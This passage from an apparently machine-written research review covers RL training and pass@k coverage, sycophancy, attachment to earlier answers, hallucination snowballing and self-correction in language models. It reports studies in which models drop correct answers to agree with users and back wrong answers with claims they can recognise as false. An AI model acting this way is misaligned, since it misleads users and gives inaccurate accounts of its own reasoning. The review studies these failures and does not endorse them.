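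Zhou tried almost the opposite remedy. Training went ahead as usual on problems the base model solved at least once in eight attempts. On the rest, Zhou replaced the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The table compares this method with some simpler changes. Each row comes from a single run, so the figures differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
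|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Stop after 300 of 1,000 updates | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| Add a reward for higher entropy | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| Penalise movement from the base model on all problems | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Leave out the problems that would have been anchored | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Anchor those problems to the base model | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Stopping early gave the same pass@1 with better coverage, which supports the overtraining explanation. But the anchored model kept practising on problems the base model could already solve, and it still had the best coverage, above the base model's 69.1%. So practice on solved problems doesn't have to destroy rare solutions if something else preserves them. The two explanations are compatible if this practice pushes the model to narrow and rare solutions are lost because training seldom samples them. The entropy reward also improved coverage,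 but it made the model less reliable on a single attempt, probably because it also discouraged the model from settling on correct answers to easy problems.

Adaptive replay protects rare solutions more directly. Before training, Li, Galhotra and Cardie collected up to three varied correct solutions to each problem from the base model. During training, they tracked the probability of each stored solution and trained the model on it again only if that probability had dropped. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 was 41.2% with replay and 37.9% with GRPO alone, so preserving old solutions did not make the model less reliable.

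They counted a solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. Ordinary GRPO caused severe forgetting by this measure, while replay reduced it to between 0% and 4% of solutions. Small changes can meet this threshold, because a 300-token solution becomes ten times less likely if each token's probability drops by less than 1%. Their tests also stopped at eight attempts, where GRPO's average was still slightly above the base model's, so they could not show whether replay prevents the losses that appear at large k.

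Evolution strategies keep the same kind of reward but change how the model learns from it. The method makes copies of the model with small random changes to all the parameters, scores each copy's answers, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. If the reward itself caused the narrowing, this method should narrow models too.

Ba and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, using about the same amount of computation for each. They trained three models on school arithmetic and tested each on six kinds of task. GRPO scored below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of the 18 comparisons, while evolution strategies raised the average for every model. But when a fourth model was trained on harder mathematics, GRPO's average pass@32 was 78.0%, slightly above the base model's 77.4%, so GRPO does not always narrow the set of solvable problems.

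Guessing is a more serious problem here than in the programming tests. One of the six tasks, GPQA, consists of science questions with four possible answers, so random guessing would get almost every question right at least once in 32 attempts. A model that gave the same answer to a question every time would look much narrower, even if it were equally capable. Five of GRPO's 15 shortfalls came from multiple-choice tasks, but the other ten included all three programming comparisons, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

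Evolution strategies generally improved pass@1 by less than GRPO did. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, average pass@1 rose from 44.1% to 45.9% with evolution strategies and to 47.1% with GRPO. Its pass@32 rose from 78.6% to 80.4% with evolution strategies but fell to 77.0% with GRPO. The model trained with evolution strategies would therefore solve more problems if a program could check 32 answers, even though its first answer is correct less often than the GRPO model's.

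## How models treat their own earlier answers and a user's objections

When a program runs a model 256 times on a problem, every attempt starts from the same question. In a conversation, the model's earlier answers and the user's comments on them stay in its input and affect what it writes next.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. If the model correctly answers Canberra but switches to Sydney when the user says he thinks it's Sydney, it is being sycophantic. If it wrongly answers Sydney and repeats that after the user pastes in an Australian government page naming Canberra, it gives too much weight to its earlier answer. It might also add a new false claim to support the old one, such as that the parliament building overlooks Sydney Harbour, which researchers call snowballing.

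Sycophancy, attachment and snowballing are all failures to weigh evidence, although the first looks like flexibility and the other two look like rigidity. A sycophantic model gives too much weight to the user's opinion, and a model that sticks to a mistake or builds on it gives too much weight to what it has already written.

### A standard for changing an answer

Whether a model should change its answer depends on how confident it was and how strong the new evidence is, whoever offers it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives a probability p to the one it chose. An adviser who is right a fraction a of the time then picks the other option. The model's new probability for its own answer should be

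new p = p(1 − a) / ( p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a )

Say the model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. If they disagree, the probability that the model is right is therefore 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so it should become less confident but keep its answer. If it had started at 60%, it would have dropped to about 39% and should have switched. With two options, a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

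An adviser who is right half the time on questions with two possible answers is no better than a coin flip, so the model should ignore the adviser's answers. A user who just asks "Are you sure?" also provides very little evidence, although people may ask it more often about wrong answers. The question can still lead the model to recheck its work, and anything it finds is new evidence.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

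Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this standard. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told Gemma that another model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, had agreed or disagreed with it, or they left the other model's answer blank. The researchers had invented the other model and its answers. They then asked Gemma for a final answer.

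When the model made its final choice, it could see its first answer in half of the cases, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". This comparison is only possible with a model, because nobody can make a person forget an answer they have just given.

When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. The question and the advice were the same in both cases, so the difference came from seeing its first answer. The table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure.

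| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With no advice and its first answer hidden, the model was almost perfectly calibrated. Seeing its own answer made it overconfident, although the answer contained no new information. When the first answer was hidden, an adviser's disagreement lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement moved it by about the right amount. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out, so the model looked more reasonable than it was.

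The overreaction is easiest to see with weak advisers. With its first answer hidden, the model switched half the time at a confidence of 0.77 when the adviser was right 50% of the time, and at 0.92 when the adviser was right 60% of the time. Those thresholds should have been 0.50 and 0.60. An adviser no better than a coin could therefore often overturn an answer that the model thought was three-quarters likely to be right. (The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the adviser had learned from the same data, so these thresholds are only approximate.)

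The model might have kept its visible answers simply by copying them. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and inserted the wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying. They also repeated the latitude test but told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. Showing the answer then no longer made the model more likely to keep it, with 33.2% of answers changing when visible and 31.3% when hidden.

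*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect in six newer open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it made the model's confidence more accurate.

Gemma's first answer gave it no reason to be more confident, because it had answered without writing out any reasoning and could draw on the same parameters again. By contrast, someone who worked out an answer carefully and has since forgotten how can sensibly trust it.

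A user usually can't see a model's probabilities and has to rely on the confidence it states. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Stated confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether the model has weighed an objection properly.

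### Early assumptions in a conversation

Users often give the details of a request bit by bit, and the model may guess at those still missing. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting complete requests into pieces. One request was to work out how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will give three hours instead of the correct five.

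A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per message. Across 15 tested models and six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, scores were on average 39% lower than when the tested model got the complete request at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original score, so splitting the request lost little information.

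Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times. The models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation went. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give complete answers too early and then rely too much on them after receiving more information.

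In a further test on four of the tasks, the user's last message repeated every piece of the request. GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when the same list of pieces was the only message in the conversation. In both versions, the last message contained all the information the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score by about 14 points. But the test can't separate the effect of the model's attempts from that of the user's earlier messages.

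*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were unusually passive. They moved on to the next piece even when the model had assumed something wrong, whereas a real user who heard "three hours" might point out that some of the snowballs melt. The paper also argues that guessing is not always a mistake. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance, so some of the loss comes from misunderstanding that a more active user could correct.

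### When one false claim leads to another

A model can also build on its own mistake within a single answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often got wrong, and the models produced further false claims to support their wrong answers. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. In most cases, then, the models supported an earlier answer with a claim they could identify as false on its own.

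*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a simple model of this, called hypothesis lock-in. Once a model makes a first guess, text that agrees with the guess becomes more likely than text that contradicts it. This is probably true of most human writing too, since people usually explain an answer to support it. If so, a model could learn to snowball just by fitting its training data well.

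A model can repeat an error without being attached to its earlier answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when models first answered a question directly and then solved it with full reasoning, they often reached the same wrong answer. A mistaken belief could lead a model to repeat the error even if it had never seen its first answer. To tell attachment from a persistent false belief, researchers need a comparison like the one between visible and hidden answers.

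Errors also accumulate in long tasks made up of very simple steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their context included their own earlier ones. Telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but removing older steps from the context helped considerably. Removing steps only works when the model no longer needs them for the task.

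Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing gets worse as models grow. In long factual answers from the Qwen3 models, a claim that followed a false claim was more likely to be false than one that followed a true claim, by a factor of 1.08 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

But these ratios don't show that the largest model was more accurate than the smallest after both true and false claims. After a true claim, the smallest model's next claim was false 74% of the time, compared with 29% for the largest. Multiplying by the ratios gives roughly 80% and 50% after a false claim. The smallest model's ratio also could not have been higher than about 1.35, because 74% multiplied by anything larger would exceed 100%.

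Even so, a false claim raised the chance of another by about 6 percentage points in the smallest model and about 21 in the largest. Some of this may be because a model that gets one fact wrong about an obscure person will probably get the next one wrong. Chakrabarti found that the effect remained within answers that mixed true and false claims, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

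### Where sycophancy comes from

Early research traced sycophancy to preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed which features of a response predicted that people would prefer it. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

More recent studies have weakened this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of preference data and found that the preferred responses agreed with users slightly more on average. But many pairs were tied, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate.

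*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) looked for sycophancy in both instruction-tuning and preference data. It found a pattern in the models' internal representations that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly the training examples matched it. Instruction-tuning examples matched about as strongly as preference examples, except for OLMo 3, where the preference examples matched more strongly. A model could therefore learn some of its sycophancy before any preference training, by closely imitating agreeable responses.

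### Sycophancy in current models

Leading models now do well on some older tests of sycophancy, such as whether a model drops its answer when a user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found rates of sycophancy so low that these tests could no longer distinguish between methods. Social sycophancy, or trying too hard to protect the user's self-image, is more persistent. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's way of presenting a situation too readily half the time, though the sample had only ten prompts.

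Factual sycophancy also remains common when the user suggests a specific answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models with hard multiple-choice questions. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed credible sources, such as an expert, far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better accuracy record. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

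Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer and that only correctness counted, but the user's false claim influenced them about as much as before. This suggests that sycophantic models mostly treat the user's opinion as evidence about the question and give it too much weight, whether or not agreeing could please anyone.

### When a less sycophantic model is just more stubborn

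Reducing sycophancy could also make a model ignore good evidence. To measure this risk, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had first answered wrongly, with the user or a reliable source suggesting the right answer. This made half of all suggestions correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

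Opus 5 was much less sycophantic by this measure, but it also rejected most of the advice from reliable sources. Some of the difference between the models may come from how confident they were, since a confident model should be harder to persuade. But Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern within individual models. When they told a model not to be sycophantic, it followed both users and reliable sources less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated. In open-weight models, disabling a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy also weakened their response to corrections from reliable sources.

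Training models to resist users can also make them reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models that had learned from examples of resisting users. When a user corrected a wrong answer, these models accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time, depending on the model. A method based on reinforcement learning raised this to between 64.8% and 79.6% while still reducing sycophancy.

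*SWAY* (2026) found that simply telling models not to be sycophantic made Llama agree with users more and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus too ready to disagree. Asking the models to reason about counterfactual cases worked better, and they still responded to legitimate new information.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured the good and bad effects of an objection together. Lee gave four small models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them reply before giving a final answer. If a model starts with accuracy a, abandons a fraction k of its correct answers and corrects a fraction c of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

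change = (1 − a)c − ak

so the objection helps whenever a is below c/(c + k). With replies of up to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B started at 66.0%, abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

A test that requires short answers can therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it would be in normal use. The result also depends on the model's initial accuracy. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6% on an easier set of questions, just above its break-even point of 74.2%. It lost 1.2 points after the objection, although this too could be due to chance.

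Lee also tried steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal representations. In Qwen3-4B, one setting stopped the model from abandoning any correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, so the setting just made the model less likely to change its answers. The test did not let the model reason before answering, and steering might work better with full replies. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) did find settings that made models respond better to real evidence without making them yield more to unsupported claims. But it reported the best setting for each model, so developers may not get results as good in practice.

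### Size, reasoning and longer conversations

The evidence on model size is mixed. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis. These suggestions lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but by 39 points for the weaker ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that stronger models also better resisted a unanimous majority on moral questions.

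In contrast, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models wrong hints on hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 followed 8 out of 100 hints, while GPT-3.5 followed none. The paper attributes this to GPT-3.5 being too weak to construct an argument for the wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed 24% to 32% of the hints.

Whether larger or smaller models keep their first answers more often depends on the task. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new facts that changed the correct answer to a reasoning problem. When the problem involved general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time and the smaller GPT-5-mini only 2%. When it involved inherited properties, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer just 5% of the time, while Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, did so 64% of the time. Laban and colleagues found that scores fell by similar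 percentages in small and large models, but the small models started with lower scores, which had less room to fall.

Most of these comparisons involve models that also differ in how their developers trained them. Lee's comparison within the Qwen3 family is less affected by this problem. With full replies, the 4-billion-parameter model abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. The 8-billion-parameter model abandoned 12.6% and corrected 43.1%, so doubling the size made almost no difference. None of these studies measured how sycophancy or attachment changes with a model's fit to its training data, so they don't test the original claim directly.

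The effect of reasoning is also unclear. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen3 models with long reasoning were more accurate on medical questions than versions without it, but more easily misled by a user who claimed to be an expert. The models often used their reasoning to justify the user's wrong suggestion. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that reason about images and found no consistent link between the length of their reasoning and sycophancy.

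Reasoning seems to help more with a model's own accumulated errors. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier research found that mistakes in the history of a long task led to further mistakes in Qwen3 models of every size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The effect disappeared when the models used long reasoning. Yet the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested did no better than the other models when users revealed their requests gradually. The reasoning models wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

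Longer conversations don't necessarily make models less reliable. Laban and colleagues found that splitting a request into two messages was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini unreliable, and that splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that every leading model tested eventually gave up a basic commitment during a structured argument. But the researchers kept adjusting their arguments until each model gave in, so the arguments may have mattered more than the length of the conversation. A fairer test of length would give the same argument after two neutral messages and after fifty.

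## Whether models can find and correct their own errors

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without outside feedback, tools or an answer key. It has nothing new to consider, unlike a model given an adviser's answer or a user's objection.

Fixing a mistake can take three steps: detecting it, locating it and repairing it. In the melting-snowball problem from the previous section, a model might answer that the boy will have 60 snowballs after three hours. The model detects the error if it flags three hours as wrong. It locates the error if it identifies that the calculation left out the melting. It repairs the error if it works out that the boy gains only 12 snowballs an hour and so needs five hours.

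Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these steps separately on school mathematics problems and found that a model can succeed at a later one after failing at an earlier one. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong. When Li told it to check and correct the same solutions, it fixed 43 of them, perhaps by simply solving the problems again. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but fixed only 45. (Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have got a perfect score.)

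### Early gains and the answer key

*Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) helped to popularise the idea that a model can improve its answers by criticising and rewriting them, several times if necessary. But according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often fail to improve on reasoning tasks without feedback based on the correct answers. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had often overstated how well self-correction works because they used impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons.

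If an experimenter uses an answer key to decide when a model should stop revising, the model's accuracy can rise even if it detects none of its own errors. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, never repeating a guess, and the experimenter tells it to try again whenever the key shows it is wrong. It will have the right answer 25% of the time after one try, 50% after two and 100% after four.

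A comparison of answers before and after self-correction can also be unfair even without an answer key. If the first prompt is vague and the second explains exactly what a good answer needs, the second answer will probably be better even if the model hasn't noticed a mistake. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that Huang and colleagues often found lower accuracy after self-correction when the request for a critique contained no such help.

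Later results depend heavily on the method. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared several methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over a range of models. Self-Refine raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.1% to 81.8%, but on commonsense questions only from 80.0% to 81.1%. Reflexion, tested without the outside tools it normally uses, lowered accuracy by 10 points on the mathematics questions and 16 points on the commonsense questions.

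Self-Refine's largest gain was 22 points on GPQA, the four-option science questions. But the models averaged only 18.6% before correction, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. Something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the first score, such as answers in the wrong format, and a second attempt could fix that without better reasoning.

### Accuracy after each round

Reviewing can also spoil right answers, so its overall effect depends on two rates. Let A be the share of answers that are right before a round of review, r the share of right answers that the model keeps, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

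next A = A · r + (1 − A) · c

For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, keeps 90% of its right answers and repairs 20% of its wrong ones. After one round, it has 54 + 8 = 62 right answers. If the rates stay the same, it has about 63 after the next round.

The gains shrink because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. They stop when a round leaves the accuracy unchanged, so that A = A · r + (1 − A) · c. Solving for A gives

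limit = c / (1 − r + c)

which is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 67%, in this example. This is the same as the break-even accuracy for a user's objection in the previous section. After t rounds from a starting accuracy A₀, the accuracy is

Aₜ = limit − (r − c)ᵗ · (limit − A₀)

so each round in the example removes 30% of the remaining distance to the limit.

The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. If the model had started with 80 right answers and the same two rates, repeated review would have lowered its score towards 67. With an answer key, the model never changes a right answer, so r is 1 and the formula gives a limit of 100% for any repair rate above zero.

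Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived these formulas and tested them on eight sets of questions, using eight models that are now old. They measured the two rates in a single round of review and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured scores. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still approached the same value.

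The rates may not stay constant, however. Suppose a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, never spoils a right answer, and repairs half of its wrong answers in the first round. The formula predicts 80 right answers after the first round, 90 after the second and eventually 100. But if half of the errors were slips that the model always catches and the other half were misunderstandings that it never catches, its score would reach 80 and stay there. A limit calculated from one round is therefore only a rough guide, and it can hide the errors that would show closure.

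### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues suspected that self-correction would work best when a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, in which the model gets a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and must find values that satisfy all of them. Finding those values can require a long search, but checking them only requires going through the list.

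They tested five models on satisfiability problems and on two collections of hard questions. BBEH contains 23 kinds of reasoning task, some of them multiple-choice, and HLE contains expert-level questions from many subjects. On satisfiability, each model answered, then received the problem and its answer again and wrote a final version. On BBEH and HLE, it also wrote a critique before revising. They ran only one round of review.

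DeepSeek V3.1 initially got 184 of 234 satisfiability problems right. It then changed one of those answers to a wrong one and corrected 34 of the 50 wrong answers, so r is 183/184 and c is 34/50. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 140 of 400 multiple-choice BBEH questions right. It then changed 53 of those answers to wrong ones and corrected 51 of the 260 wrong answers. The table gives the rates for these and three other cases, with the limits implied if the rates stayed constant.

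| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Right answers kept (r) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | After one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability | 78.6% | 0.995 | 0.68 | 92.7% | 99% |
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 65.0% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, multiple-choice BBEH | 39.0% | 0.92 | 0.11 | 42.8% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice BBEH | 35.0% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34.5% | 34% |
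| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice HLE | 11.0% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 13.5% | 14% |

Claude Haiku's limit on BBEH is slightly below its starting accuracy, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Its score hardly moved, even though 104 of its 400 answers switched between right and wrong. On the same questions, DeepSeek corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Haiku, but it gained accuracy because it kept most of its right answers.

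The difference between r and c shows how much the correctness of the final answer depends on that of the first. If the two rates were equal, the final answer would be just as likely to be right after a wrong first answer as after a right one, and the model might as well have answered the question afresh. Claude Haiku came close to this on HLE, where it kept 5 of its 22 right answers and corrected 22 of its 178 wrong ones. Its score rose, but it showed little ability to tell which answers needed changing.

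Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each of the 23 BBEH tasks. The average gain from self-correction tended to be larger on tasks rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. (A value of 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.) The gain also tended to be larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54.

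Many individual tasks don't fit the pattern well. The largest gain in accuracy, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles, which had a checkability rating of only 36 out of 100, while the most checkable task, completing sequences of brackets, gained 3.1 points. Two tasks that do fit are counting objects, which was rated 70 and gained 10.1 points, and recommending a film, which was rated 8 and lost 4.3. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation between checkability and the change in accuracy was just 0.13, perhaps because it made few mistakes on many of the tasks.

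The prompts may account for some of the gains. The first satisfiability prompt told the model to analyse the problem and find values that satisfied every condition. The second told it to act as a strict, sceptical verifier and check the conditions one by one. On open-ended BBEH tasks, the first prompt described the model as a short-answer engine, while the last prompt told it to go straight to its reasoning and final answer. Stav and colleagues checked that the later prompts contained no hidden labels or new facts about the task, but good advice on how to work can help as much as a new fact. A fairer test would give the same advice in the first prompt and allow the same amount of reasoning.

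The prompts are a less convincing explanation for why DeepSeek kept 183 of its 184 right answers on satisfiability. If it had only solved each problem again, it would probably have got more of them wrong the second time. It seems to have identified which of its answers were right, as one would expect on a task where answers are easy to check.

A model can make pointless changes when it reviews its work without a clear standard to check against. In Codenames, a word game, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess certain words. When told to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often, and their scores rose.

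### The same mistake in the model's reply and the user's message

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because nothing prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. The model continued the unfinished reply in the first case and wrote a new reply in the second.

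Tsui tested 14 open models without long reasoning on three sets of problems: trivial questions with wrong answers, school arithmetic solutions into which Tsui had inserted errors, and real errors that language models had made on harder mathematics. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics |
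|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| The model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui measures the gap between the first two rows as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

which is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%, for school arithmetic. The average over all the models and problem sets was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. These models could clearly solve the problems and reject the wrong answers, so the missing step was starting to check.

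This agrees with the finding that Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see that answer. But the two versions of Tsui's test differ both in whose error it is and in whether the model has to respond. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can end its own reply after an answer that looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of starting a new turn. "Wait" may work partly because the model can't sensibly end its reply on that word.

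The test also contains only errors, so it measures c but not r. Adding "Wait" to every reply could also make a model abandon some right answers, so a developer would need to measure both effects before adopting the method.

The gap was much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. Tsui collected wrong solutions that three models had written and failed to correct, then presented them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems. The models were able to catch at least those errors, but the rest may have been beyond their ability, or may have needed a different prompt or more attempts. The blind spot of 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many everyday errors a better trigger would fix.

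### Whether stronger models correct themselves less

Li reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which more accurate models correct a smaller share of their own errors. Such a pattern would directly support the original claim. DeepSeek-Chat answered 94.0% of 500 mathematics problems correctly, Claude 3 Haiku 70.4% and GPT-3.5 66.4%. When Li told each model to check and correct its own wrong solutions, DeepSeek fixed 5 of 30 (17%), Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29%, and GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%).

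The evidence for even this simple difference is weak. The 95% confidence intervals run from 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and from 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5, so DeepSeek's true rate could be as high as GPT-3.5's. If DeepSeek had a 27% chance of fixing each error, it would still fix five or fewer out of 30 about 15% of the time.

DeepSeek had already solved most of the problems that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so its remaining errors were probably on harder problems. The made-up figures below show how this selection effect could produce the paradox even if the stronger model were better at correcting every kind of error.

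| Hypothetical model | Easy errors repaired | Hard errors repaired | All errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40 of 100 | 4 of 68 | 44 of 168 (26%) |
| Stronger | 1 of 2 | 4 of 28 | 5 of 30 (17%) |

The stronger model repairs a larger share of the easy errors and of the hard ones, but a smaller share overall because nearly all its errors are hard. Li offers a similar explanation, the error depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors come from misunderstanding the problem rather than from faulty arithmetic. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. However, the models classified their own errors, so a model that misunderstood a problem may also have misclassified the mistake.

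Li also gave the models hints about where each error was, based on the locations they had identified themselves. Li reports that the hints hurt all three models, but the paper's figures show this for only two. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude's from 29% to 13%, while DeepSeek fixed eight errors instead of five. Tyen and colleagues found in an earlier paper, which Tsui cites, that models can correct reasoning errors once they are given the locations. A wrong location could easily do more harm than no location, so the accuracy of the hints may explain the different results.

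A better way to compare models is to give them all the same errors. Silver and colleagues did this with seven open models of 7 to 671 billion parameters. They took the opening of a solution, introduced a mistake such as a shifted decimal point or a wrong operation, and had each model continue as if it had written the opening itself.

On school arithmetic problems with inserted errors, Command R7B, the smallest model, reached the right answer in 8.8% of cases, Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) in 16.3%, Llama 3.3 (70 billion) in 46.4%, and DeepSeek-R1, the largest, in 87.0%. Without the errors, all seven models scored between 87.7% and 96.4% on the same problems. These differences in arithmetic ability are far too small to explain the wide range of scores with errors, so the stronger models must have been better at recovering from them.

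This is the opposite of Li's pattern, but it doesn't show that size is the cause, because the models came from different families and R1 had also learned to write out long reasoning. The inserted mistakes may also have been easier to notice than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. A model usually makes a mistake because it rates the mistake as plausible.

By contrast, QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, recovered in 66.4% of cases when the opening came from its own solution, but in only 24.0% when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ started its usual self-checking only when the opening was in a familiar style. Reinforcement learning may have tied its ability to correct errors to a particular way of writing, which would be a more specific kind of rigidity than the general decline Li suggests.

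### Training for self-correction

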